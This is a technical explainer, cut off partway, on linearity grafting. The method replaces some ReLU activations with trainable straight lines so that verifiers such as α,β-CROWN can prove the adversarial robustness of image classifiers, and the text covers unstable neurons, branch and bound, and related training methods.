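# Linearity grafting: replacing activations with straight lines so that neural networks can be verified

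## What makes a neural network hard to verify?

Linearity grafting changes a trained neural network so that a computer program can prove things about it. It replaces the usual bent activation function with a straight line in some of the network's neurons, and further training then repairs most of the damage. The method comes from *Linearity Grafting* (2022), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. It belongs to the field of neural network verification, which aims to prove that a network behaves as it should on every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tried.

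Much of the demand for such proofs comes from adversarial examples. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too slight for a person to notice. Testing can find such copies, but it cannot show that none exist, because there are too many to try. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, there are 5^3,072 possible copies. Proofs are also needed outside image recognition. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and proved, for instance, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

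### The verification problem

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies an activation function to z, most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

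A network is robust at an image x₀ if it picks the correct class for every input x whose pixels each lie within a fixed number ε of the corresponding pixels of x₀. This condition on x is written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two brightness levels out of 255. Let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. Verifying robustness means proving, for each rival, that the smallest value of f over all permitted x is positive.

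Verification would be trivial if the network had no activation functions, because the layers would collapse into a single linear function aᵀx + c, whose minimum over the region is aᵀx₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The activations make the problem hard. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes a very long time on the worst instances.

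Verifiers deal with this in two ways. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler function that never exceeds f, and uses it to compute a lower bound on f. If the bound is positive, the property holds, but if it is negative, the result is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. A complete verifier always reaches a yes or no given enough time. The complete verifiers discussed in this report do so by running an incomplete verifier thousands of times.

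### Unstable neurons

Over the permitted region, a neuron's pre-activation stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For the first layer, these limits follow directly from the formula for a linear function. For later layers, a verifier computes them from the earlier layers, and the resulting range is usually wider than the true one.

These pre-activation bounds divide the ReLUs into stable and unstable neurons. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) = z throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Permitted inputs may fall on both sides of the bend, so the verifier has to account for both pieces.

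Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the weights, the image and ε. A larger ε widens the interval [l, u], so that it straddles zero for more neurons. Katz and colleagues note that one early approach considered only input regions so small that no ReLU switches between active and inactive. This makes the problem easy but verifies only an approximation of the desired property.

An incomplete verifier handles an unstable ReLU by enclosing it between straight lines. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) bounded the output below by 0 and z, and above by u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The three lines form a triangle for each unstable ReLU, and a linear-programming solver can then find the smallest f that the triangles allow. Such solvers are slow on large networks, so faster methods keep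 the upper line but replace the two lower lines with a single line αz, where α is between 0 and 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, so every α gives a valid bound, though some give much tighter bounds than others.

Once each unstable ReLU has a line below it and a line above it, the verifier can work backwards from the output, using a procedure called CROWN. It writes f as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, then replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, so that the result never exceeds f. This result is linear in the previous layer's ReLUs, and the verifier repeats the step until it has a lower bound on f that is linear in the pixels.

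A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the method at work, and where it fails. Let

f(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, and the second has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so both are unstable. We can easily check the property by hand. Below x = −0.5, both ReLUs are zero and f is 0.6. Between x = −0.5 and x = 0, f falls as 0.1 − x, and above x = 0 it rises as 0.1 + x. The minimum is 0.1, so the property f(x) > 0 is true.

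Now relax it. The first ReLU has a positive weight and gets the lower line αx. The second has a negative weight and gets the upper line, which works out at 0.75x + 0.75. Substituting,

f(x) ≥ −0.15 + (2α − 0.75)x.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the interval is −0.15 − |2α − 0.75|. Setting α = 0 gives −0.9, and α = 1 gives −1.4. The best choice, α = 0.375, removes the slope and gives −0.15. The full triangle with the same l and u also gives −0.15. An incomplete verifier of this kind therefore has to return "don't know", even though the property holds by a clear margin.

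The shortfall of 0.25 is relaxation error, and all of it comes from the second neuron. At x = 0, the first neuron's lower line touches the ReLU. The second neuron's upper line is at 0.75 there, while its true output is 0.5.

### Branch and bound

An unstable neuron causes trouble because either piece of its activation function may apply. One remedy is branch and bound, which treats the pieces separately. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Chen and colleagues used, does this roughly as follows.

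1. Compute l and u for every neuron and a lower bound on f over the whole region, improving the slopes α by gradient ascent. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and split the problem in two. In one half z ≥ 0 and the ReLU equals z; in the other z < 0 and the ReLU equals 0. That neuron needs no relaxation in either half.
3. Compute a new lower bound on f in each half.
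4. Drop every subproblem with a positive bound. Keep the rest, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no subproblem is left (the property holds), when an input with f(x) ≤ 0 turns up (it fails), or when the time runs out.

In the toy network, one split is enough if it is on the second neuron. When x + 0.5 ≥ 0, f = 0.1 + 2·ReLU(x) − x, and the lower line with α = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.1. When x + 0.5 < 0, f = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x), and α = 0 gives a bound of 0.6. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof.

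Splitting the first neuron helps less. If the verifier keeps the second neuron's limits at −0.5 and 1.5, the bound stays at −0.15 in both halves, and two more splits are needed. If it recomputed the limits after the split, the bound would immediately rise to 0.1 in both halves. Recomputing makes sense in a network this small, but it is slow in a large one. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report that it takes up to 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. They look for a way to update the limits with less computation, but write that existing implementations fix them at the start. When the limits are fixed, the choice of neuron matters a good deal. A common rule scores each candidate by a quick estimate of how much its split would raise the bound. A more careful rule shortlists the best few and computes the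 actual bounds before choosing.

The two Greek letters in the verifier's name stand for two sets of adjustable numbers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) contributed the tuning of α in *Fast and Complete*, and ran it on graphics processors in batches of 200 to 400 subproblems. They also found that fast bound propagation makes a split neuron linear but then drops the condition that justified doing so, so the search can split every neuron and still fail to reach an answer.

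This happens in the toy network if the search splits both neurons and reaches the case x ≥ 0 and x + 0.5 < 0. No x satisfies both conditions, so the verifier should discard the case. But bound propagation only minimises the formula f = 0.6 + 2x over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which gives −1.4. No neurons are left to split, so the search cannot make further progress. Xu and colleagues fell back on a linear-programming solver for such cases.

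Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the solver. For each split they add a penalty term with a multiplier β ≥ 0. The term is −βz where the condition is z ≥ 0, and +βz where it is z < 0. This term is never positive inside the subproblem, so the lower bound remains valid for any β ≥ 0. In the empty case above, the bound becomes 0.6 + 2x − β₁x + β₂(x + 0.5). Setting β₁ = β₂ + 2 cancels the x terms and leaves 0.6 + 0.5β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ grows, showing that the case contains no inputs. With this addition the search is complete, because the bound in each case is exact once the search has split every unstable neuron.

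α,β-CROWN has since gained further components and kept its place, ranking first of seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tools earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

### Why the number of unstable neurons matters

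Each unstable neuron can be on either of its two linear pieces, so U of them can produce up to 2^U combinations. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same growth in older, general-purpose solvers, which may have to consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear problem for each. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Stable neurons add no combinations, so the exponent is U rather than the size of the network.

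This is a worst case. Real searches usually end far sooner, because a subproblem with a positive bound needs no further splitting, but how much sooner varies enormously between networks. Wang and colleagues ran their verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit per property. On the network called Deep, it needed an average of 41 branches and under 6 seconds. On the one called Base, it needed about 208,000 branches and 118 seconds, and 3% of the properties still timed out. An older verifier based on linear programming explored only about 1,000 branches per property on Base, took an average of 2,368 seconds, and timed out on 36%.

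Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers that rely on linear programming. This helps a great deal in practice, but in the worst case verification time grows as 2^U, where U is the number of unstable neurons. A thousandfold speed-up therefore allows only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. Reducing U lowers the exponent.

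Unstable neurons also loosen the bound, because each one that the search has not yet split adds its own relaxation error. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), and it grows as the interval widens on either side. The backward pass multiplies these gaps by the weights between the neuron and the output and adds them up, as though every neuron could be at its worst point at the same time, which may be far from what any actual input can produce.

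The errors also compound from layer to layer. Suppose the toy function f were the pre-activation of a neuron in a later layer. Its true range is 0.1 to 1.1, so the new ReLU would never switch off. But the verifier's computed lower limit is −0.15, so it has to treat the neuron as unstable, enclose it in a triangle, and perhaps split it. Loose bounds early in a network thus create unstable neurons later on, which loosen the bounds further. Chen and colleagues observe that with enough unstable neurons, the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

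The two effects compound. When bounds are loose, the search discards fewer subproblems early, so it goes deeper into a tree that was already larger. A linear neuron needs neither a triangle relaxation nor a split, so grafting replaces the activations of some of these neurons with straight lines.

### Measuring robustness

Four measures recur in the work on grafting. Standard accuracy (SA) is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy (RA) is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Verified accuracy (VA) is the share that a verifier proves robust within a time limit. The unstable neuron ratio (UNR) is the share of all neurons that are unstable.

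To measure RA, Chen and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping them within ε of their original values. They ran 100 steps from each of 100 starting points. To measure VA, they gave α,β-CROWN 300 seconds per image and counted a timeout as a failure.

The share of images on which a network is truly robust lies between VA and RA. VA cannot overstate this share, because any image that a sound verifier has proved robust is robust. RA cannot understate it, because the images the attack flipped are not robust, though a better attack might flip more. The gap between VA and RA consists of images on which both the attack and the proof failed. This reasoning assumes that both figures refer to the same images. Chen and colleagues measured RA on the full test sets but VA on only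 the first 1,000 images, because verification takes a lot of computation, so small differences between the two mean little.

The lower limit on robust accuracy from verification sometimes equals the upper limit from attacks. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues verified 24.8% of 1,000 images, and their attack also gave an upper limit of 24.8%, so that is the network's robust accuracy on those images. More often there is a gap, as with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B-Adv, where they verified 46.5% of 200 images against an upper limit of 65.0%. Plain CROWN, without branch and bound, verified only 21.5% of the same images on that network. Verified accuracy (VA) therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, and a low VA is not evidence that a network is fragile.

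How the network was trained matters just as much. Adversarial training attacks the training images as it goes and fits the network to the attacked versions. This makes the network more resistant to attacks but doesn't prove that a stronger attack would fail.

Certified training computes or approximates a bound on the worst loss that any permitted perturbation could cause, and trains the network to minimise that bound. These networks are much easier to verify, but they often lose standard accuracy. Training also takes longer, with Chen and colleagues citing schedules of 2,000 and 3,200 passes through the training data, compared with 100 to 200 for adversarial training.

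Verification performs worst on adversarially trained networks. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network called ConvBig on CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255. It reached a standard accuracy of 84.90% and a robust accuracy of 68.10%. On average, 17.75% of its neurons were unstable, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 1.30% of the images. The network's true robustness could therefore be almost anywhere between 1.30% and 68.10%.

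## How did researchers come to replace activations with straight lines?

Researchers first tried to make verification practical by building better verifiers. They later started changing the networks themselves, and gradually moved to changing individual neurons.

### The first complete verifiers

Early work relied on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic, and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. To verify a network, researchers write its layers, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the desired property as a formula, so that any solution is a counterexample. Ehlers reports that a method from 2010 handled networks of 6 nodes, and a solver from 2015 already struggled with 26.

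Those networks had smooth activation functions. A ReLU is simpler to encode, since its two pieces add only an "or" to the formula, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each ReLU. Katz and colleagues reduced the work with Reluplex, a solver that treats each ReLU as a single constraint linking its input and output, and splits it into two cases only when necessary. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that this made it possible to verify networks an order of magnitude larger. This was enough for the collision-avoidance networks but not for image recognition. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes Reluplex as computationally infeasible even for a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

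Ehlers combined a logic solver with a linear-programming solver in a tool named Planet. The logic solver picks a piece for one neuron after another. Between choices, a linear program built from the triangle relaxation checks whether any input could still satisfy all the choices made so far. If none could, Planet identifies a small set of conflicting choices and excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

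Ehlers tested Planet on an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes. Of these, 18 were ReLUs and 48 were max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. The rest were pixels or linear nodes. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that the network would not read a particular 3 as a 4 if pixels away from the image's border changed by up to 8% of the intensity range. With changes of up to 12%, Planet had no answer after four hours.

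Mixed-integer programming is another route to a complete verifier. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable d that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities then fix its output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and d = 0 forces y = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle. A stable ReLU needs no d, so the difficulty of verification depends largely on how many ReLUs are unstable.

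Xiao and colleagues used the fastest verifier of this type that they knew of, written by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. They ran it on an adversarially trained MNIST network with three hidden layers, at ε = 0.1 and with up to an hour per image. It proved robustness for 19 of the first 100 images. On average, 1,518 ReLUs were unstable.

### Designing networks for verification

Ehlers had hoped that verification tools and easier-to-verify architectures would develop together. Kuper and colleagues then proposed specific ways to make networks easier to verify. Developers could accept a smaller and perhaps less accurate network, or compress a large one by removing weights and storing the rest at low precision. They could replace one large network with a family of small ones, as the designers of the collision-avoidance system had done because of hardware limits. They could also choose ReLUs over smooth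 activations. In the group's initial experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

This was a three-page progress report with no measurements, and its proposals concern the network as a whole. Xiao and colleagues went further in the same year by changing how the network trains. They aimed for sparse weights (many weights are zero) and stable ReLUs.

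### The ReLU stability loss

To make ReLUs stable, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. For a ReLU with pre-activation bounds l and u, the penalty is

F(l, u) = −tanh(1 + l·u),

summed over all ReLUs and multiplied by a weight that sets its importance. The product l·u is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so F is near 1 for a ReLU whose interval extends far on both sides of zero and near −1 for one whose interval is well to one side. For example, l = −2 and u = 2 give 0.995, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5 give −0.24, and l = 0.5 and u = 2.5 give −0.98. The sign of l·u would identify unstable ReLUs exactly, but it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so it provides no gradient for training to follow.

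The penalty also tends to move a neuron towards the side of zero where most of its interval already lies. If l and u could change freely, gradient descent would lower u at a rate proportional to |l| and raise l at a rate proportional to u, so the limit nearer to zero would move faster. When l·u is strongly negative, tanh is almost flat, so the penalty has little effect on the neurons with the widest intervals.

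Training must recompute the bounds l and u at every step, and a linear-programming solver would be too slow for this. Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which computes each layer's bounds from those of earlier layers using only matrix multiplications. The resulting intervals can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty covers every unstable ReLU and some stable ones.

For sparsity, they used two standard techniques. An ℓ1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes many weights towards zero, and small-weight pruning then sets every weight below 0.001 to exactly zero. They added the techniques one at a time to the MNIST network at ε = 0.1:

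| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Average solving time (s) | Verified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 2,970 | 19.00% | 99.17% |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 505 | 22.0 | 82.17% | 99.00% |
| + small-weight pruning | 503 | 11.7 | 89.13% | 98.99% |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 6.4 | 91.58% | 98.94% |
| + ReLU stability loss | 101 | 0.5 | 94.33% | 98.68% |

The top row covers 100 images with a time limit of one hour each, while the other rows cover all 10,000 with a limit of 120 seconds each. In the last row, the verifier left only about five of the 10,000 images undecided.

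Xiao and colleagues attribute the benefit of sparsity to the smaller linear programs it produces. This seems to be only part of the reason, because the ℓ1 penalty also removed two-thirds of the unstable ReLUs. Small-weight pruning better isolates the effect of smaller programs, since it halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues later objected that sparse weights do not necessarily make activations stable, which is consistent with the small-weight pruning result.

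The stability loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and lowered standard accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With a larger weight on the loss, verification became 65 times faster and standard accuracy fell by one point. CIFAR-10 was harder. At ε = 2/255, solving was 1.6 times faster, but verified accuracy rose only from 45.53% to 45.93%, while standard accuracy fell from 64.64% to 61.12%. At ε = 8/255, verified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than a digit classifier does.

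A ReLU that this loss has stabilised still has its bend, but the perturbations no longer reach it. The ReLU can be active throughout the permitted region around one image and inactive throughout the region around another.

ReLU pruning, the fourth row of the table, does remove it. Xiao and colleagues describe the technique in an appendix as a basic improvement. They replace a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of training images activate it, and with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, if more than 90% do. Both replacements are straight lines, with slopes of 0 and 1. This step cut the number of unstable ReLUs from 503 to 278 and lowered standard accuracy by 0.05 points.

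The idea of replacing a ReLU with a line to speed up verification dates from at least 2018, but Xiao and colleagues selected neurons by their behaviour on unperturbed training images and allowed only two lines. Chen and colleagues cite that work for weight sparsity and the stability loss, but do not mention ReLU pruning.

### Dead neurons and the ramp

Certified training also produces stable neurons as a side effect. One widely used form computes bounds by interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer.

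In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues found that most neurons in such a network were "dead" on CIFAR-10, meaning that u ≤ 0. In a normally trained network, more than 95% were unstable. The researchers measured this separately for each image, over the region of permitted perturbations, and averaged the results over 100 test images. A neuron that is dead for one image may therefore be active for another.

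Dead neurons make a network robust because they block perturbations. They also block gradients, which can stop the network from learning. When most activations in a layer are zero, the layer can represent less about the image. Chen and colleagues likewise associate the inactive neurons in certified training with lower standard accuracy, although they do not cite this paper.

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proposed a different activation function, the parameterised ramp. In its simplest form it is min(max(0, z), r), which rises like a ReLU until z reaches r and is flat after that. Training sets r separately for each neuron. A neuron can then resist perturbations when its output is r, as well as when its output is zero. Some variants give the flat parts a small slope to let gradients through.

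With IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best ramp variant raised verified accuracy from 44.81% to 52.16% and standard accuracy from 60.78% to 65.83%. A leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, achieved part of the gain in verified accuracy without a ramp, reaching 47.98% verified and 67.70% standard accuracy. The ramp helped much less with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that uses tighter bounds early in training. Verified accuracy with that method was 53.97% with ReLUs and at most 54.33% with ramps.

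The ramp also suits some verifiers better than others. Lyu and colleagues computed bounds without branching, so the ramp's extra bend made little difference to them. But a branch-and-bound search may have to consider three pieces for each ramp, compared with two for each ReLU.

### What activation pruning removes

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing the parts it needs least. Most methods remove individual weights, or whole channels or layers, but some remove activations, so that the chosen neurons always output zero. Such a neuron is stable for every image, which makes activation pruning a natural comparison for grafting. Chen and colleagues used three methods as baselines:

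- **Stochastic activation pruning (SAP)**, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples, removes the activations with the smallest magnitude.
- **Gradient-based activation pruning (GAP)** removes the activations with the smallest gradients, on the reasoning that a small change in their output would hardly affect the loss. Chen and colleagues took this criterion from a 2020 method by Ye and colleagues for speeding up training.
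- **Hydra**, which Sehwag and colleagues published in 2020, learns during training which weights a robust network can do without. Chen and colleagues adapted it to learn which activations to remove.

The grafting experiments therefore use adapted versions of GAP and Hydra, and the results are not evidence about the methods in their original roles. All three methods score a neuron by its importance to the network's output, regardless of whether it is unstable, so they may use much of their budget on neurons that were never an obstacle to verification.

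### From the zero line to any line

A pruned neuron outputs 0 for every input, so its activation is the line az + b with a = 0 and b = 0. Pruning uses this line because a neuron that always outputs 0 can be deleted, which saves storage and computation. Verification only requires the activation to be linear, so Chen and colleagues kept the neuron and learned a and b during training. They describe pruning as a special case of grafting that restricts the network more than verification requires.

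Other lines are just as easy for the verifier to process. Suppose neuron j feeds the next layer with weight wⱼ. After grafting, it contributes

wⱼ(aⱼzⱼ + bⱼ) = (wⱼaⱼ)zⱼ + wⱼbⱼ.

The verifier multiplies the weight wⱼ by aⱼ and adds wⱼbⱼ to the next neuron's constant. This requires no bounds l and u for neuron j, whatever the values of aⱼ and bⱼ. However, only a line with zero slope stops a perturbation. Any other line passes some of it on, which can widen the bounds of later neurons.

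The toy network from the previous section, f(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), shows the benefit of choosing the line's slope and intercept freely. The pre-activation of its second neuron, z = x + 0.5, runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Replacing that neuron's ReLU with zero changes its output by up to 1.5, replacing it with the identity changes it by up to 0.5, and replacing it with the line 0.75z + 0.1875 changes it by at most 0.1875. In all three cases a verifier can prove without a split that the network's output is positive, with minimum values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0375 respectively. However, each proof applies to the altered network, and the freely chosen line changes the original network least of the three.

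Chen and colleagues compared replacing neurons with zero and replacing them with trainable lines on CNN-B, a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. In both cases they replaced half of the neurons, chosen by the same rule based on importance and instability. Verified accuracy rose from 37.40% in the original network to 48.40% with zeros and 50.40% with lines. Standard accuracy was 73.19% with zeros and 74.08% with lines. Zeros alone provided 11 of the 13 points gained in verified accuracy, so on this network most of the benefit came from linearising suitable neurons, and the choice of line mattered less. Trainable lines added the other two points, or about 20 of the 1,000 images tested. The unstable neuron ratio was 5.60% with zeros and 5.36% with trainable lines, so the lines' non-zero slopes did not lead to more unstable neurons overall.

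### Linear activations for privacy and speed

Other researchers were removing ReLUs at about the same time for reasons unrelated to verification. Ben Dror, Raviv and colleagues (2021) wanted networks with fewer layers, which run faster on many devices. In *Layer Folding*, they replaced each activation σ(z) with αz + (1 − α)σ(z), with a separate trainable α for each layer, and added a penalty that pushed α towards 1. Once α exceeded 0.9, they replaced that layer's activation with the identity. Two adjacent layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no non-linearity between them can be merged into a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 20 to 56 layers lost little accuracy until about eight non-linear layers remained, and much more below that.

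In *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference*, Cho, Joshi and colleagues (2022) replaced ReLUs with straight lines to speed up networks that run while both the user's data and the owner's model stay encrypted. Linear operations under encryption can be almost as fast as ordinary ones, but each ReLU needs a slow cryptographic circuit, and ReLUs take up about 90% of the running time in typical networks. The method gives every ReLU its own coefficient c and outputs c·ReLU(z) + (1 − c)z, so c = 1 keeps the ReLU and c = 0 leaves the straight line z. All coefficients start at 1, and a growing ℓ1 penalty pushes them down until few enough ReLUs remain. The method then rounds each c to 0 or 1 and fine-tunes the weights. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, a network cut from about 492,000 ReLUs to 49,900 reached 73.75% accuracy. The best earlier method reached 69.50%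 with a similar number.

Cho and colleagues also compared linearising neurons with pruning them. Their argument resembles the one for grafting, because a linearised neuron keeps the weights that pruning would remove. They considered a network with hidden layers of widths d₁ and d₂ in which fractions α₁ and α₂ of the ReLUs remain, and derived upper limits on how many training examples it can memorise. The limit is higher for linearisation than for pruning by α₁(1 − α₂)d₁d₂. A higher upper limit does not prove that a linearised network can memorise more, but their experiments agree with the theory, as linearised networks matched the accuracy of a strong channel-pruning method with about a quarter of the ReLUs.

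Both these methods replace a ReLU only with the identity, whereas grafting also trains the line's slope and intercept. They select which ReLUs to linearise by the effect on accuracy, regardless of instability. The resulting networks should still be easier to verify than the originals, because a linearised ReLU can no longer be unstable.

The two lines of work developed separately. Cho and colleagues presented their method at ICML 2022, where grafting was also presented, but cite no verification research. Chen and colleagues cite neither private inference nor layer folding. Ben Dror and colleagues, who published before either, do cite private-inference papers and mention private inference as a possible use of their method. As late as 2024, Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel wrote in *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference* that the effect of linearised private-inference models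 on robustness remained unexplored. They report linearised networks that classify clean, corrupted and attacked images more accurately than baselines with over ten times as many ReLUs.

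## How does linearity grafting choose and replace neurons?

Chen and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and give every neuron two scores. They replace the activations of the chosen neurons all at once, then train the altered network for another 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They tested most of these design choices separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, grafting half of the neurons in either the seven-layer ConvBig or the smaller CNN-B.

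Small differences between these results aren't reliable, because verified accuracy was measured on 1,000 images and each setting has a single reported result, with no measure of variation between training runs. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, re-ran the method on ConvBig and got 35.30% verified and 77.73% standard accuracy, compared with the original 39.12% and 62.23%.

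### The starting network

Adversarial training needs a freshly attacked copy of each training image, and a ten-step PGD attack takes ten gradient computations to produce one. Fast adversarial training makes do with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss:

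δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x)).

The single step finds the most damaging permitted perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region. If the gradient varies a lot, the step can miss the damaging perturbations entirely, and training may then collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, meaning that nearly parallel gradients had become nearly perpendicular.

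Their remedy, GradAlign, adds this cosine to the training loss as a penalty,

1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation within the permitted range. Chen and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.2 and train for 200 epochs.

Grafting may not need GradAlign at ε = 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the fast training methods they compared performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, and GradAlign made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Chen and colleagues did not test grafting without GradAlign. It might help verification slightly, because the gradient changes direction when ReLUs switch from one linear piece to the other, and penalizing those changes discourages some of the switching. But GradAlign compares gradients at random points, whereas verification must account for the worst point, and 17.75% of ConvBig's neurons were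 still unstable after this training.

Han and Kim tried the 2022 grafting method on ConvBig networks trained with two other single-step schemes, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO. Verified accuracy rose from 2.60% to 44.70% with FGSM-MEP and from 5.10% to 40.90% with FGSM-PCO, while standard accuracy fell by about seven points in both cases. Grafting therefore does not seem to depend on one training scheme, though the comparison included no networks trained with a multi-step attack.

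### Scoring instability

A graft applies to every image, but a neuron may be unstable around some images and stable around others. Chen and colleagues therefore look for neurons that are often unstable. They use α,β-CROWN to compute pre-activation bounds, count the images on which each neuron is unstable, and rank the neurons by this count. The instability score rᵤ is this rank scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the most frequently unstable neuron at 1.

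The linearity grafting paper does not specify which images were used for the count. If they were test images, the choice of neurons would have been partly fitted to the images later used to measure verified accuracy. Han and Kim use the same count in their own method and compute it on between 2,000 and 4,000 training images. They found that the sample size made little difference to standard, robust or verified accuracy.

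The count doesn't measure how unstable a neuron is. A neuron with limits of −0.01 and 0.01 counts as much as one with limits of −5 and 5, but the largest gap between the verifier's upper line and the ReLU, −ul/(u − l), is 0.005 for the first and 2.5 for the second. Han and Kim's weighted interval score accounts for the width of the interval.

### Scoring significance

Choosing neurons to graft by instability alone could destroy much of what the network has learned, so Chen and colleagues also estimate how much each neuron matters, using the same criterion as gradient-based activation pruning. If a neuron's output h changes by a small amount Δh, the loss changes by about (∂ℓ/∂h)·Δh. They therefore rank the neurons by the size of the gradient ∂ℓ/∂h and scale the rank to give the significance score rₛ, again between 0 and 1.

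This reasoning holds only for small changes. Replacing a ReLU with a line can change its output a lot, and the gradient at the current output gives little information about the loss after such a large change.

In *Accelerating CNN Training by Pruning Activation Gradients*, Ye, Dai and colleagues (2019) used these gradients only to speed up training. They observed that most are close to zero and barely affect the weight updates, so they randomly dropped small ones and made the backward pass up to 5.92 times faster. They kept all the neurons in the network, so their results do not show that a neuron with a small gradient is unnecessary.

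Chen and colleagues tested that separately. They pruned a growing share of activations, choosing them by gradient, by magnitude, by Hydra's learned scores or at random, and measured standard and robust accuracy. Choosing by gradient preserved accuracy best until about 85% of the activations had been pruned, after which Hydra did moderately better. This is reasonable but indirect support for rₛ, because the experiment set activations to zero instead of replacing them with trainable lines and did not measure verified accuracy.

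### Balancing the two scores

The selection rule combines the scores into γ·rᵤ − rₛ and picks the neurons with the highest totals. The weight γ sets how much instability counts relative to significance. Chen and colleagues lower it from 2 to 0 as they select more neurons. To graft 20% of a network, for instance, they pick four batches of 5%, with γ at 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. They finish selecting neurons before replacing any.

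Four invented neurons show how the preference changes:

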